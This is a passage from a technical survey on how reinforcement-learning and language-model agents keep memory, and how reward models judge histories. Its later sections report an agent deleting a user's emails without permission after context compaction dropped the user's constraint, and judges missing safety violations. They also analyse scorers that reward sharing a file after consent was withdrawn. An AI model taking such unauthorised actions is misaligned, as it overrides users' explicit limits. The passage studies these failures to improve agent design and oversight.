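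Allchin found a similar limit in language models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models read the symbols as text and had to answer without writing out their reasoning. After training to predict the remainder for *k* = 3, 5 or 7, they achieved 48% to 62% of the possible improvement over chance with eight symbols, but only 13% to 25% with 24 symbols. With 24 symbols, the largest model did not outperform the smallest by more than four percentage points. Each figure comes from one training run and is a lower bound on what the model could learn.

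Reward training on the counter with *k* = 7 was unstable. Five of six runs with the 3-billion-parameter model came close to the best possible score, but none stayed there, and four of them fell below random play. In two collapsed models that Allchin examined, a linear probe could still identify the state with about 80% accuracy, compared with 14% to 20% by chance. These models had kept information about the state but no longer acted well on it. The information didn't necessarily come from reward training, because a probe could identify the state even more accurately before that training began.

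These models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so the results don't set a limit for today's largest systems. The ban on written reasoning also matters, because a model that may write down the remainder after each symbol can read it back at the next step instead of carrying it in its activations.

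## Memory kept outside the agent's network

Instead of carrying its memory in a hidden vector, an agent can write to something outside its network and read the result back with its next observation. Suppose the corridor robot can always see a small board, which it can mark or wipe at each step. The robot can then deliver the coffee by following a fixed rule: go left while the board is blank, mark it in cell 1, and go right while it is marked.

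### Actions that write

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *The Act of Remembering*, study agents of this kind. At each step, the agent picks one action for the environment and another for the memory, then sees the new observation together with the new memory state. Any algorithm for policies that use only the current observation can train it. The idea dates from 1993, but earlier attempts with bits worked only in small environments. Toro Icarte and colleagues compare four types of memory:

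| Memory | Contents | The agent's choice at each step |
|---|---|---|
| B*k* | *k* bits | New values for all the bits |
| K*k* | The last *k* observations | None |
| O*k* | *k* observations that the agent saved | Whether to save the current observation |
| OA*k* | *k* saved observations, each with the action taken | Whether to save the current pair |

Bits are the most flexible. Let |*O*| be the number of observations, |*A*| the number of actions, and *u* the largest number of belief states the agent could have at any one observation. An optimal policy then needs at most

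⌈log₂ |*O*|⌉ + ⌈log₂ |*A*|⌉ + ⌈log₂ *u*⌉

bits. For the corridor this gives 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, although the board shows that one is enough. But each extra bit doubles the number of write actions. An agent with four moves and six bits has 256 combined actions to choose from, while with O6 it has eight.

Bits also let the agent record things that never happened. Suppose the robot has learned the rule with the board, and a one-step method such as Q-learning now updates its estimates with γ = 0.9. In cell 4 with the board marked, the robot is one step from the desk, so that situation is worth 1. In cell 3 with a blank board, it could move right and mark the board at the same time, which the method estimates at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Fetching the coffee is worth only 0.59, so the robot switches to marking the board without having fetched the coffee, and earns nothing.

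Toro Icarte and colleagues call this a non-Markovian shortcut. In a three-step task of theirs, Q-learning switched back and forth between an optimal policy and one that earned nothing. An O1 memory removes the shortcut in the corridor, because the robot can save the observation "cell 1" only while it is in cell 1. Including more steps of reward in each estimate also helps. In the task where a button switches off a hidden downward force, a learner that used 20 steps did far better than one that used five.

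### Why writing is hard to learn

Writing a mark on the board doesn't help the robot until it acts on the marks, and acting on them doesn't help until they carry information. The active maze in the previous section had the same difficulty. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that a learner can fail for this reason even if it knows the exact value of every action under its current policy.

In one example, the agent chooses twice from the actions 0, 1, 2 and 3, and always sees the same observation. The best sequence, 0 then 2, earns 1, while 1 then 3 earns 0.75. The agent starts with random choices and repeatedly shifts its policy a little towards the actions with the highest current value. While its first choice is still random, ending with 2 earns an average of (1 − 0.5 − 5 − 5) / 4, or about −2.4, because 2 earns a negative reward after any first action except 0. Ending with 3 earns about 0.56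 on average. The agent therefore settles on 1 then 3, however many bits of memory it has.

The agent could escape by writing one mark after action 0 and another after any other action, then playing action 2 only after the first mark. But at the start all marks have the same value. The proof assumes a fixed rule for breaking such ties, so the agent writes the same mark whatever it did. The theorem shows that a sufficient memory doesn't guarantee success, but not how often learners fail. In a simulation of this task, an agent with five bits of memory ended at 0.75, while one with an OA1 memory, which stores the action itself, found the best sequence. In another small task, the OA1 agent got stuck instead.

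Larger experiments used the PPO algorithm with 30 runs per method. In the cookie domain and a version of the 2-keys domain, agents with O6 or OA6 memories solved the task, while LSTM agents did no better than random. In two grid tasks designed to test memory, agents with O3 or OA3 memories found good policies in every run, but about half the LSTM runs ended with poor ones. In two Atari games shown one frame at a time, O3 agents did as well as agents given the last three frames in Pong and beat the LSTM agents in Seaquest. OA3 agents did badly in both games. Work by Ni and colleagues suggests that better tuning might have helped the LSTM agents.

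These agents solved the cookie domain without the event detectors that the designer had to supply for the learned reward machines. The designer still chose the buffer's size and what it could hold.

### Observations that guarantee something about the past

The board is a device that someone added to serve as memory. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, ask when an ordinary environment can also serve as memory. They call an observation *o* an artifact of another observation *o*′ if the agent can see *o* only after seeing *o*′.

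In one example, a reader named Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading and unfolds it when she returns. She can see a folded page (*A*), an unfolded page (*B*) or something unrelated (*C*), and *A* never appears unless *B* came before it. Suppose she sees *B* at step 2, *C* at steps 3 and 4, and *A* at step 5. If *A* always comes three steps after *B*, she can drop *B* from her record, because she can infer it from *A*.

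The reduction theorem generalises this. If a history *H* contains *m* observations and at least one artifact, there is a shorter history *H*′ with *m* − 1 observations that predicts the next observation equally well:

I(*O*ₜ₊₁; *H*) = I(*O*ₜ₊₁; *H*′).

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Martin and colleagues prove the result by splitting the left side into the information in *H*′ and the information the dropped observation adds once *H*′ is known. The second part is zero because the artifact is still in *H*′ and determines the dropped observation.

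The proof assumes a fixed gap between the two observations, but the definition allows the gap to vary. If Alice may return after any number of days, a folded page shows that she once saw an unfolded one, but not when. Deleting the earlier observation can then remove the record of when it happened, which might matter for a prediction. Martin (2026), in slides also titled *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, adds a condition to the definition on the steps between the two observations.

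The definition also covers observations that nobody would call a memory aid. The corridor robot can reach the desk in cell 5 only from cell 4, so the desk is an artifact of cell 4. The robot can therefore drop cell 4 from its history, but seeing the desk gives it no information about the coffee. A cup on its tray is much more useful, since it replaces everything in the history that the reward depends on. In both cases the theorem guarantees that the robot can drop one observation, but not that the artifact preserves the fact the task requires.

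### A path on the floor

Martin and colleagues tested whether visible paths let smaller agents do well. An agent moves through a 13-by-13 grid, earns a reward of 1 each time it reaches a goal, and then returns to the start. Each cell has its own faint black-and-white pattern, and the agent sees at most the 3-by-3 block of cells around it.

The reward depends only on the agent's location, and the agent chooses actions from its current view alone, so it keeps no record of the episode. Martin and colleagues measure memory as the number of learnable weights, which store what the agent has learned over its lifetime. The main agent is linear, with 16 to 576 weights per action. The table shows its average total reward over 30 random seeds.

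| What the agent can see | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path 8 steps too long | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Path that veers away from the goal | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Path from a random walk | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
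| Geometric landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| The agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

With the shortest path in view, an agent with 16 weights scored more than three times as high as one with 64 weights and no path. Martin and colleagues conclude that the path replaced up to 48 weights per action. But the linear agents have one weight per pixel, so the smallest sees only a 4 by 4 pixel patch of its own cell. Many of those patches look alike when there is no path, so the smallest agent may fail because it sees too little as much as because it has too few weights.

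Their neural-network agents all receive the full view, which removes this problem, but the evidence for them is weaker. A three-layer network with 16 units per layer averaged 4,313 with the shortest path, while one with 32 units per layer and no path averaged 4,179. The standard errors are 60 and 133, so the difference could be due to chance. With two layers, the wider network without a path did better than the narrower one with the shortest path.

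With 16 weights, the linear agent did about as well without markings as with the random path or the landmarks. The path that veers away raised the average score of neural networks at every size, but a smaller network with this path never passed the test against a larger one without a path. For linear agents with 576 weights, this path worked as well as the shortest path. An agent that followed it would miss the goal, so large agents probably use it to tell locations apart. Martin ranks the random path below the other two imperfect paths for linear agents, but at 64 weights the random path beat both.

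The fixed paths also have little to do with the theorem. They exist before the agent's first step, so seeing one doesn't reveal where the agent has been. In the full view, each cell already looks different from the others without a path, and adding a path doesn't change which earlier observations a later observation guarantees. The shortest path works more like a sign that points to the goal. An experimenter who knew the route put it there, so I would count it as memory that the designer supplies and the environment displays.

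The fading trail is closer to memory in the ordinary sense, because each mark shows where the agent has recently moved. An agent with 256 weights and a trail scored 7,599, significantly more than the 6,434 of a 400-weight agent without one. The trail doesn't explain the whole gap, because the larger agent also did worse when neither had a trail. The same comparison wasn't significant at the other sizes. The designer supplies the rule that draws and erases marks, the environment keeps them, and the agent's movements determine what they record. The agent isn't rewarded for leaving a useful trail, and Martin lists as an open question whether agents can learn to do so on purpose.

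### Language models that write their own notes

Many language-model agents write notes on purpose, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the record of a long task no longer fits, the agent replaces it with a summary, a step known as context compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever the summary leaves out does not reach the model in later steps.

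*MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to rewrite its memory at every turn. The agent writes a short internal state, then sends a search query or gives its answer. After reading the search results, it writes a new state, and the system deletes the older text. The agent can still see the original questions throughout. It is rewarded only for correct final answers, so it has to learn what to keep by how that affects those answers.

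They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on tasks that combine two questions, then tested it on longer ones. The scores are the average number of questions answered exactly right:

| Questions in the task | MEM1 | Same-sized model with the same deletions, without this training | Larger model (14 billion parameters) that keeps everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 1.87 | 0.97 | 1.55 |
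| 16 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

On tasks with 16 questions, MEM1 scored about 3.5 times as much as the larger model and used 27% as much text at its peak. But it answered fewer than two of the 16 correctly, hardly more than on tasks with eight. Training taught it to keep useful notes, though not enough of them for long tasks. The deletions also made it hard for the agent to stop at the right time, so the designers, Zhou and colleagues, had the system state how many turns were left, a count the agent's notes didn't supply.

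In *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a model reads a long document in pieces of 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). After each piece it overwrites a memory of at most 1,024 tokens, and after the last it answers a question from the memory alone. The 7-billion-parameter version answered 81% of questions correctly with 7,000 tokens of text and 72% with 3.5 million tokens, a length that requires about 700 memory updates. Without reinforcement learning, the same procedure lost much more accuracy as the text grew. Moving the key facts to the beginning, middle or end of the text made little difference to accuracy.

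The model has the question from the start, so it can look for a few relevant facts and copy them forward. This is like the maze where an agent remembers one cue, and is easier than updating a changing state such as the parity of a sequence.

Training gives every memory update in an attempt the same credit, which is the attempt's reward minus the average reward of its group. If one attempt in four succeeds, each of its updates receives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, including those that saved nothing useful. Each update in the failed attempts receives −0.25, even if it saved the right fact and a later one erased it. The problem is less severe for a hidden vector, because backpropagation computes a gradient that shows how each number affected the result. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) notes that no such gradient is available when the memory is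 text.

Language models can write a sensible summary before this training begins, so, unlike the agents that wrote bits, they don't have to discover by chance that notes are useful.

Later methods try to give summaries more precise credit. *CompactionRL* (2026) trains one model to act and to summarise, and includes the summary's tokens in the training objective. *ReSum* (2026) branches an attempt at the points where the model summarises and uses the branches to turn the final reward into feedback on individual steps. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) rewards a summary if the agent behaves after reading it as it would have with the full record. With a model of 4 billion parameters, this improved on training with the task reward alone by 4.6 percentage points on a web-search benchmark and 4.3 on a programming benchmark.

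The *RECAP* criterion treats the agent's behaviour with the full record as correct, so it does not penalise a summary for omitting an instruction that the agent would have ignored even with the full record.

### What the summaries leave out

Instructions about what not to do are especially easy to lose. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asks an agent to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but adds "don't act until I tell you to." The agent summarises the record once it exceeds 100,000 tokens, then receives a message such as "continue", which doesn't authorise any deletions. Across 100 sessions, covering five such messages with 20 random seeds each, the agent deleted emails without permission in 30. The summary omitted the constraint in 28 of those 30.

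Ordinary benchmarks can miss the loss of instructions when an agent summarises its conversation. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), models with context windows of a million tokens scored almost the same when they were forced to summarise after 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. But when agents had three rules to follow, about one was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. The paper attributes the stable scores to the benchmarks' design, which lets the agent recover its goal and progress by rereading its files. The agent can't recover the rules this way because they exist only in the conversation. In real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone far more often than descriptions of what to build.

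A scorer that checks only the finished program also gives the agent no reason to remember the rules. It is a more practical case of the corridor scorer that rewards any arrival at the desk. Training summaries on such a score could even teach the agent to discard the rules, since they take up space and never affect the reward. A designer can avoid relying on the summary by keeping the user's rules in a separate text that the system always shows the model, as *MEM1* does with its questions.

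### Reading the notes

Text is easier to inspect than a hidden vector. To read a vector, Allchin had to train a probe on examples with a known true state, whereas anyone can read a summary and check whether it contains a rule. *Lost in Context Compaction* traced 28 of the 30 failures to a missing constraint this way. Zhou and colleagues could also see their agent keep separate notes for two questions and correct an earlier mistake.

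A readable note may still leave out the reasoning that an inspector needs to check. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) includes a prompt for writing a summariser's instructions. Under those instructions, the summariser should keep a line only if it will change a later step, and drop the reasoning behind a conclusion once the conclusion is recorded. This saves space for the agent, but an inspector would need the full record, which the developer would have to store somewhere else.

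Notes can also be false. The O*k* memory holds only observations that occurred, but a summary can include an approval of the deletions that the user never gave. A reader would need the original conversation to detect the error.

A correct note also doesn't guarantee correct behaviour. In the other two inbox sessions with unauthorised deletions, the agent's notes still contained the constraint. Allchin likewise found networks whose stored state had little effect on their actions. It is easier to test whether memory affects behaviour when the memory is text, because a researcher can change one sentence in the notes, run the agent again and see whether it acts differently.

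## Learning rewards from people whose judgements depend on the past

When a person scores an agent's work, that person holds the task memory. Someone who watches a robot deliver a coffee may remember that it broke a vase on the way and give it a lower score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, turns such judgements into rewards. People rate or compare examples of the agent's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the agent trains on the predictions. If the judgements depend on earlier events, the reward model also has to infer what people remember, often from a single label at the end of each episode.

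### A hidden state in the judge

Earlier work on reward models mostly assumed that a person scores an episode by adding up independent scores for its steps. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, drop this assumption. They write the total score as

*G* = Σₜ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *h*ₜ₊₁), with *h*ₜ₊₁ = δ(*h*ₜ, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

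where *h* is a hidden state that the person updates while watching. In the coffee task, *h* records whether the robot has collected a coffee. The learner sees the states, the actions and *G*, and has to find *R*, δ and the starting value of *h* together.

The hidden state may be a fact that the person notices but the agent's state leaves out, something about the person, such as a mood, or a bias. Under the peak-end rule, for example, people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. Suppose a traveller enjoys the four days of one holiday at 6, 6, 6 and 6, and those of another at 3, 3, 9 and 8. The first has the higher total, 24 against 23, but the second has the higher average of peak and end, 8.5 against 6, so the traveller would rate it higher. A planning agent trained on an accurate model of these ratings would learn to save the best days for last. Early and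 colleagues leave open whether an agent should serve the rating or the experience, but argue that the model has to represent the bias either way.

*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) covers a more general case. A person who reads a language model's answer passes through internal states, such as amusement or frustration. Each state can depend on the whole interaction so far, including earlier internal states, and on chance. The reward depends on the environment's state, the action and the internal state. The agent sees neither the internal state nor the reward, only feedback at *p* chosen steps. With cardinal feedback, the person labels one episode, for instance as good or bad. With duelling feedback, the person compares two episodes, and the label depends on the difference between their rewards. Reward machines are a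 special case in which the internal state is the machine's memory state.

One of their examples shows what an agent loses by ignoring this state. Every episode starts in state *s*₁, and after each step a coin toss decides whether the next state is *s*₁ or *s*₂. The person is satisfied if the agent takes action 2 until *s*₂ first appears and action 1 from then on. An agent that remembers whether *s*₂ has appeared succeeds every time. An agent that knows only the current state and the step number fails in at least a quarter of all episodes. At the third step it is in *s*₁ half the time, and in half of those cases *s*₂ has already appeared. The two cases need different actions, but the agent can't tell them apart.

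### What the guarantees cover

Kausik and colleagues learn about the environment and the person separately, since the environment itself is still Markov. This avoids part of the difficulty of using the whole history as the state. Their algorithm POR-UCRL keeps every combination of transition probabilities and reward function that fits the data reasonably well. It follows the policy with the highest value under any of them, so the agent either earns a high reward or collects data that rule out some combinations. A second algorithm, POR-UCBVI, instead adds a bonus for uncertain episodes.

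For their guarantees, Kausik and colleagues assume that the observed history fully determines the internal state, and that the learner has a class of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. Over *T* episodes, POR-UCRL then loses at most of the order

(*p* *S* √(*H* *A*) + Σₕ √(*d*ₕ *c*ₕ)) · √*T*

compared with the best policy, up to logarithmic factors. Here *S* is the number of states, *A* the number of actions and *H* the number of steps, and the sum covers the steps with feedback. The quantity *d*ₕ measures how many histories can surprise the learner before its data determine the rewards of the rest, and *c*ₕ is the logarithm of the effective number of candidate functions.

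The first term comes from learning the environment and stays polynomial, but the second comes from learning the person's memory and can be huge. In the hidden lock from the section on proofs, where the agent must guess 20 binary choices, *d*ₕ is at least about a million at the last step. The theorem therefore shows that a judge with a memory needn't make the environment harder to learn, though the memory itself can still be hard to learn.

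Comparisons need a different method. Kausik and colleagues keep only the policies that could still be the best, and run the pair whose comparison is most uncertain. If a single agent chose both policies to maximise the preference for the first over the second, it would learn to pair a good policy with the worst one it could find.

### Feedback before the end

Intermediate feedback can make the lock easy to open. Kausik and colleagues consider a version that differs from the hidden lock only in that the agent may hear a click after a correct choice, as long as all its earlier choices were correct. If the click sounds half the time, the agent can try 0 for the first digit up to ten times, conclude that the digit is 1 if it hears nothing, and then do the same for the next digit. It needs at most 200 attempts and finds the code with a probability of at least 98%.

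An algorithm also has to make good use of the clicks. Even with feedback at every step, the bound for POR-UCRL remains exponential because the algorithm estimates the reward at each step separately. Kausik and colleagues prove a polynomial bound for GOLF, an existing algorithm that links its value estimate at each step to the estimate at the next. They suggest using one network for all steps in practical systems, so that the estimates stay connected.

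The benefit of more feedback also depends on its form. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) divides each episode into *m* segments. With yes-or-no labels, its bounds contain the factor exp(*H* *r*ₘₐₓ / 2*m*), where *H* is the number of steps in an episode and *r*ₘₐₓ is the largest reward per step. For 20 steps and a largest reward of 1, this factor falls from about 22,000 with one segment to 7.4 with five. But if the person reports each segment's total reward, more segments hardly help. The paper assumes that rewards depend only on the current state and action, so this result doesn't show that segment totals are useless for finding a hidden memory.

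A single label per episode can be uninformative even when the task needs no memory. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) constructs a task in which one of two actions earns slightly more at each step. The learner sees only a final label of 0 or *H*, the number of steps, and the label's average equals the total reward. With 20 steps and a difference of 0.1, choosing the better action at one step raises the chance of the higher label by 0.005. If the data contain both actions equally often, this difference takes about 160,000 episodes to reach two standard errors. With visible step rewards, one episode would reveal the better action at every step. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an algorithm that explores using only final scores or comparisons, but also proves a fundamental gap between such feedback and feedback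 at every step.

### Fitting a memory to scored episodes

Early and colleagues tested whether a network can find the hidden state in practice. Their Key task resembles the coffee errand, because an agent gets a reward for each step it spends in a treasure zone, but only after it has visited a key zone. In Timer, the reward for being in the treasure zone is -1 per step for the first 50 steps and +1 afterwards. In Moving, the treasure zone slides back and forth. In Charger, the treasure is worth more the longer the agent has charged. The fifth task requires a simulated lunar lander to spend 50 steps on its pad, then take off and hover.

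They compared a network without memory to three that use an LSTM. The table gives each network's mean squared error on the Key task, averaged over ten repeats.

| Reward model | Error in total score | Error in reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| LSTM that predicts the total | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| LSTM that predicts each reward | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| The same, with the current step as a direct extra input | 0.391 | 0.001 |

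The LSTM that best predicted the total was hardly better than the network without memory at predicting individual rewards. It calculates each reward as the difference between two predicted totals, and nothing in its training checks those differences. Predicting people's final scores accurately is therefore weak evidence that a reward model credits the right steps.

Each LSTM model then supplied rewards and its hidden state to an agent. Agents using the fourth model came closest to the performance of agents given the true reward and the true hidden state, and did better than them in Timer and Lunar Lander. Early and colleagues suggest that the learned memory was easier for the agents to use. Agents with the true reward but no memory did poorly.

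The learner had considerable help in these experiments. A formula produced the labels, and each label was the exact total, which is more informative than a typical human rating. Early and colleagues knew that two numbers were enough to store each hidden state, so they gave the LSTMs two. They also capped each kind of outcome's share of the data, so that rare but important episodes were well represented. When they swapped labels at random to imitate human error, the fourth model generally stayed more accurate than the memoryless network with clean labels until at least 30% of its own labels were wrong.

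Later work uses other forms of feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) studies ratings with several levels, given at the end of an episode. *RLAF* (2025) learns history-dependent rewards from comparisons between parts of episodes, but an automaton makes the comparisons instead of a person. This saves human effort, but someone has to supply an automaton that already contains the task memory.

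### A rule that the labels leave open

Suppose an assistant may share a user's file once the user has consented. Sharing with consent earns 1, sharing without it earns −1, and not sharing earns 0. Two reward machines fit this description. Both start in "no consent" and move to "consent" when the user agrees. The permanent machine then stays in "consent" forever, while the cancelling machine returns to "no consent" if the user withdraws consent.

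| Events | Permanent machine | Cancelling machine |
|---|---|---|
| share | −1 | −1 |
| consent, share | 1 | 1 |
| consent, share, withdrawal | 1 | 1 |
| consent, withdrawal, share | 1 | −1 |
| consent, withdrawal, consent, share | 1 | 1 |

The two machines agree on every trace without a withdrawal. Both have two states, so preferring the smallest machine doesn't help a learner choose between them. If users withdraw consent in 1% of episodes, 200 independent labelled episodes contain no withdrawal with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A withdrawal distinguishes the machines only if the assistant shares the file afterwards. If that happens after one withdrawal in ten, the probability that 200 episodes contain no informative case is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%.

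Ordinary testing might not reveal the problem either, because a reward model that has learned the permanent machine matches the user's judgements in at least 99% of episodes.

A targeted question is far more efficient. The learner can run both machines side by side and search for the shortest sequence of events that gives different rewards. The machines are in the same state after "consent" but in different states after "withdrawal", so "share" then earns 1 from one and −1 from the other. The learner can show a person this three-event episode and ask whether the assistant acted correctly. If the answer is no, the permanent machine is wrong. If people answer such questions correctly 90% of the time, the majority of three independent answers is correct about 97% of the time.

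The question distinguishes only these two machines. In a third machine, later consent might not restore permission after a withdrawal. To distinguish it from the cancelling machine, we need to ask another question, about "consent, withdrawal, consent, share". A person or an algorithm has to propose each alternative first. Angluin's L* does this systematically, and *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) replaces L*'s questions about single sequences with comparisons, which people often find easier to answer.

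### Reward models that read a whole transcript

A language-model judge can read the full record of a conversation before it scores the assistant. That history serves as its state, so it can express the cancelling rule without a separate memory, by finding the last message about consent before the file was shared and checking whether it gave or withdrew permission. But a simpler rule, "did the user consent at any point before the file was shared?", fits every label from an episode without a withdrawal. A judge trained only on such episodes could learn the simpler rule and ignore withdrawals, even though it can read them.

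Reward models sometimes ignore relevant text. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, found that removing the problem statement from the input barely changed the scores, whereas changing numbers in the solution or disrupting its reasoning had a large effect. The scores mostly reflected whether a solution was coherent, and judging that requires much less of the input than judging whether the solution answers the question.

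Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, tested judges on 1,171 pairs of records from agents that use tools. Each judge picked the better record in each pair, so guessing would score 50%. The best judge averaged 70%. On difficult planning tasks with several user messages, scores ranged from 36% to 69%. There were only 73 pairs from these tasks, so each score has a standard error of about six percentage points.

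When a user changed a request midway, weak judges often favoured the agent that had carried out the original request, an error that closely resembles the permanent machine. In long conversations, judges also often failed to penalise a final safety violation that followed a series of helpful turns. Wang and colleagues report that judges' accuracy falls sharply above 32,000 tokens. No single record in the benchmark is that long, so a judge reaches this length only when it reads two long records together, and few pairs can have contributed to the result.

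Tang, Ji and colleagues found problems at much shorter lengths in *LongRM* (2025). All four generative reward models they tested scored below 50% on two kinds of task at 4,000 tokens, although one had scored nearly 100% on one of those tasks with fewer than 1,000. To train better models, they had a strong model judge a shortened text containing only the relevant passages, then put the irrelevant passages back and trained on the long text with the same judgement. One model with 8 billion parameters improved from 31.3 to 43.9 on their full benchmark, not far above the 37.5 that guessing scores.

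All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models have appeared since. The results show that a judge can fail to use the relevant history even when it is in the input, but they don't show that current judges would fail as often.

### When the event is outside the transcript

Suppose the user withdraws consent by phone. The transcript then looks the same as one in which consent still holds, so the reward model must score both episodes the same. More data or a larger model can't help. Suppose sharing the file scores 1 with consent and −1 without it. If the user has withdrawn consent outside the transcript in 10% of such cases, and the labels reflect this, the best prediction under squared error is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An assistant trained on this reward will always share the file. If sharing without consent scores −20 instead, the average is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, and the assistant will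 never share the file, even though it has permission in 90% of cases.

The same problem arises when a summary omits the withdrawal before the judge reads the record. The guarantees of Kausik and colleagues do not cover this case, because they assume that the observed history determines the internal state. One remedy is for the environment to keep the memory, for instance in a register of current permissions that both the assistant and the judge can read.

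If the labeller reads only the transcript, the labels can hide the problem. The labeller would approve of the sharing in every such case, and the reward model could match those labels perfectly. It would still have learned to judge by what the labeller remembers, even though the task depends on what the user did.

### When the scorer and the agent remember different things

An AI system can fail at its intended task because the scorer or the agent has the wrong memory. In the consent example, suppose the user consents in every episode but withdraws that consent in 1% of them before the assistant decides whether to share.

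| Scorer's machine | Assistant remembers withdrawals | Assistant's best behaviour after a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Yes | Shares the file and is rewarded |
| Permanent | No | Shares the file and is rewarded |
| Cancelling | Yes | Keeps the file private |
| Cancelling | No | Shares the file, because it can't tell these episodes from the rest |

With the permanent scorer, an assistant that always shares earns 1.00 per episode, while one that respects withdrawals earns 0.99. Better memory and more training don't help, because ignoring withdrawals earns more. With the cancelling scorer, an assistant that respects withdrawals earns 0.99, while one that remembers only the original consent earns 0.98. The right behaviour now earns more, but the difference is so small that training may not correct the memory and an evaluator may not notice the failure. Most of Allchin's agents that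 failed to store the state also earned low rewards, but low reward is an unreliable sign of this failure when the decisive event is rare.

An agent can also lose track of a fact it had earlier. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes language-model agents that found the correct evidence but later used distorted values from it, especially in long contexts. A perfect reward would penalise the resulting mistakes, but it would not necessarily make the agent's memory more reliable.

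This argument shows that such failures are possible, but not that they are common. The two machines are equally small, but a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about consent before it is given any labels, and may well start out treating consent as something people can withdraw. The choice between the machines would then not depend on the labels alone. How far such background knowledge can be trusted is an empirical question, and the judges that favoured outdated requests had it too.

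### Behaving well with less memory

One reply is that an agent may behave well without the full task memory. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) give this some formal support in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*. They define a setting for learning from comparisons, called a Markov decision contest, and prove that policies using only the current state do as well there as policies using the whole history. This can't hold for every judge with a memory, because policies using only the current state fail at least a quarter of the time in the coin-toss example of Kausik and colleagues.

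The consent example partly supports the reply. If the assistant asks "May I share this file now?" immediately before sharing, and follows the answer, it needs to remember only the last message. A new "yes" puts both machines in the "consent" state, so the designer can tell that sharing is allowed without knowing which machine is right.

Whether training produces this habit depends on the penalty for asking. If each question carries a penalty of *c*, the assistant that asks earns 0.99 − *c* from the cancelling scorer. The assistant that remembers only the original consent earns 0.98 without asking, so asking is better only if *c* is below 0.01. If the penalty for wrongful sharing is 10 instead of 1, the limit rises to 0.1.

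With the permanent scorer, asking the user doesn't solve the problem, even if asking carries no penalty. If the user has withdrawn consent and answers "no", the scorer still gives 1 for sharing the file and 0 for keeping it private. The assistant then has all the information it needs to behave well, but it gets a higher reward for ignoring the answer.

The designer could also simplify the scorer by rewarding sharing only if the previous message was a "yes". An assistant that asks every time is then optimal, if asking reduces the reward only slightly. But this reward fails the stricter test of Skalse and Abate, because it doesn't rank imperfect policies correctly. An assistant that relies on valid consent from an hour earlier receives the same penalty as one that shares the file without ever having permission.
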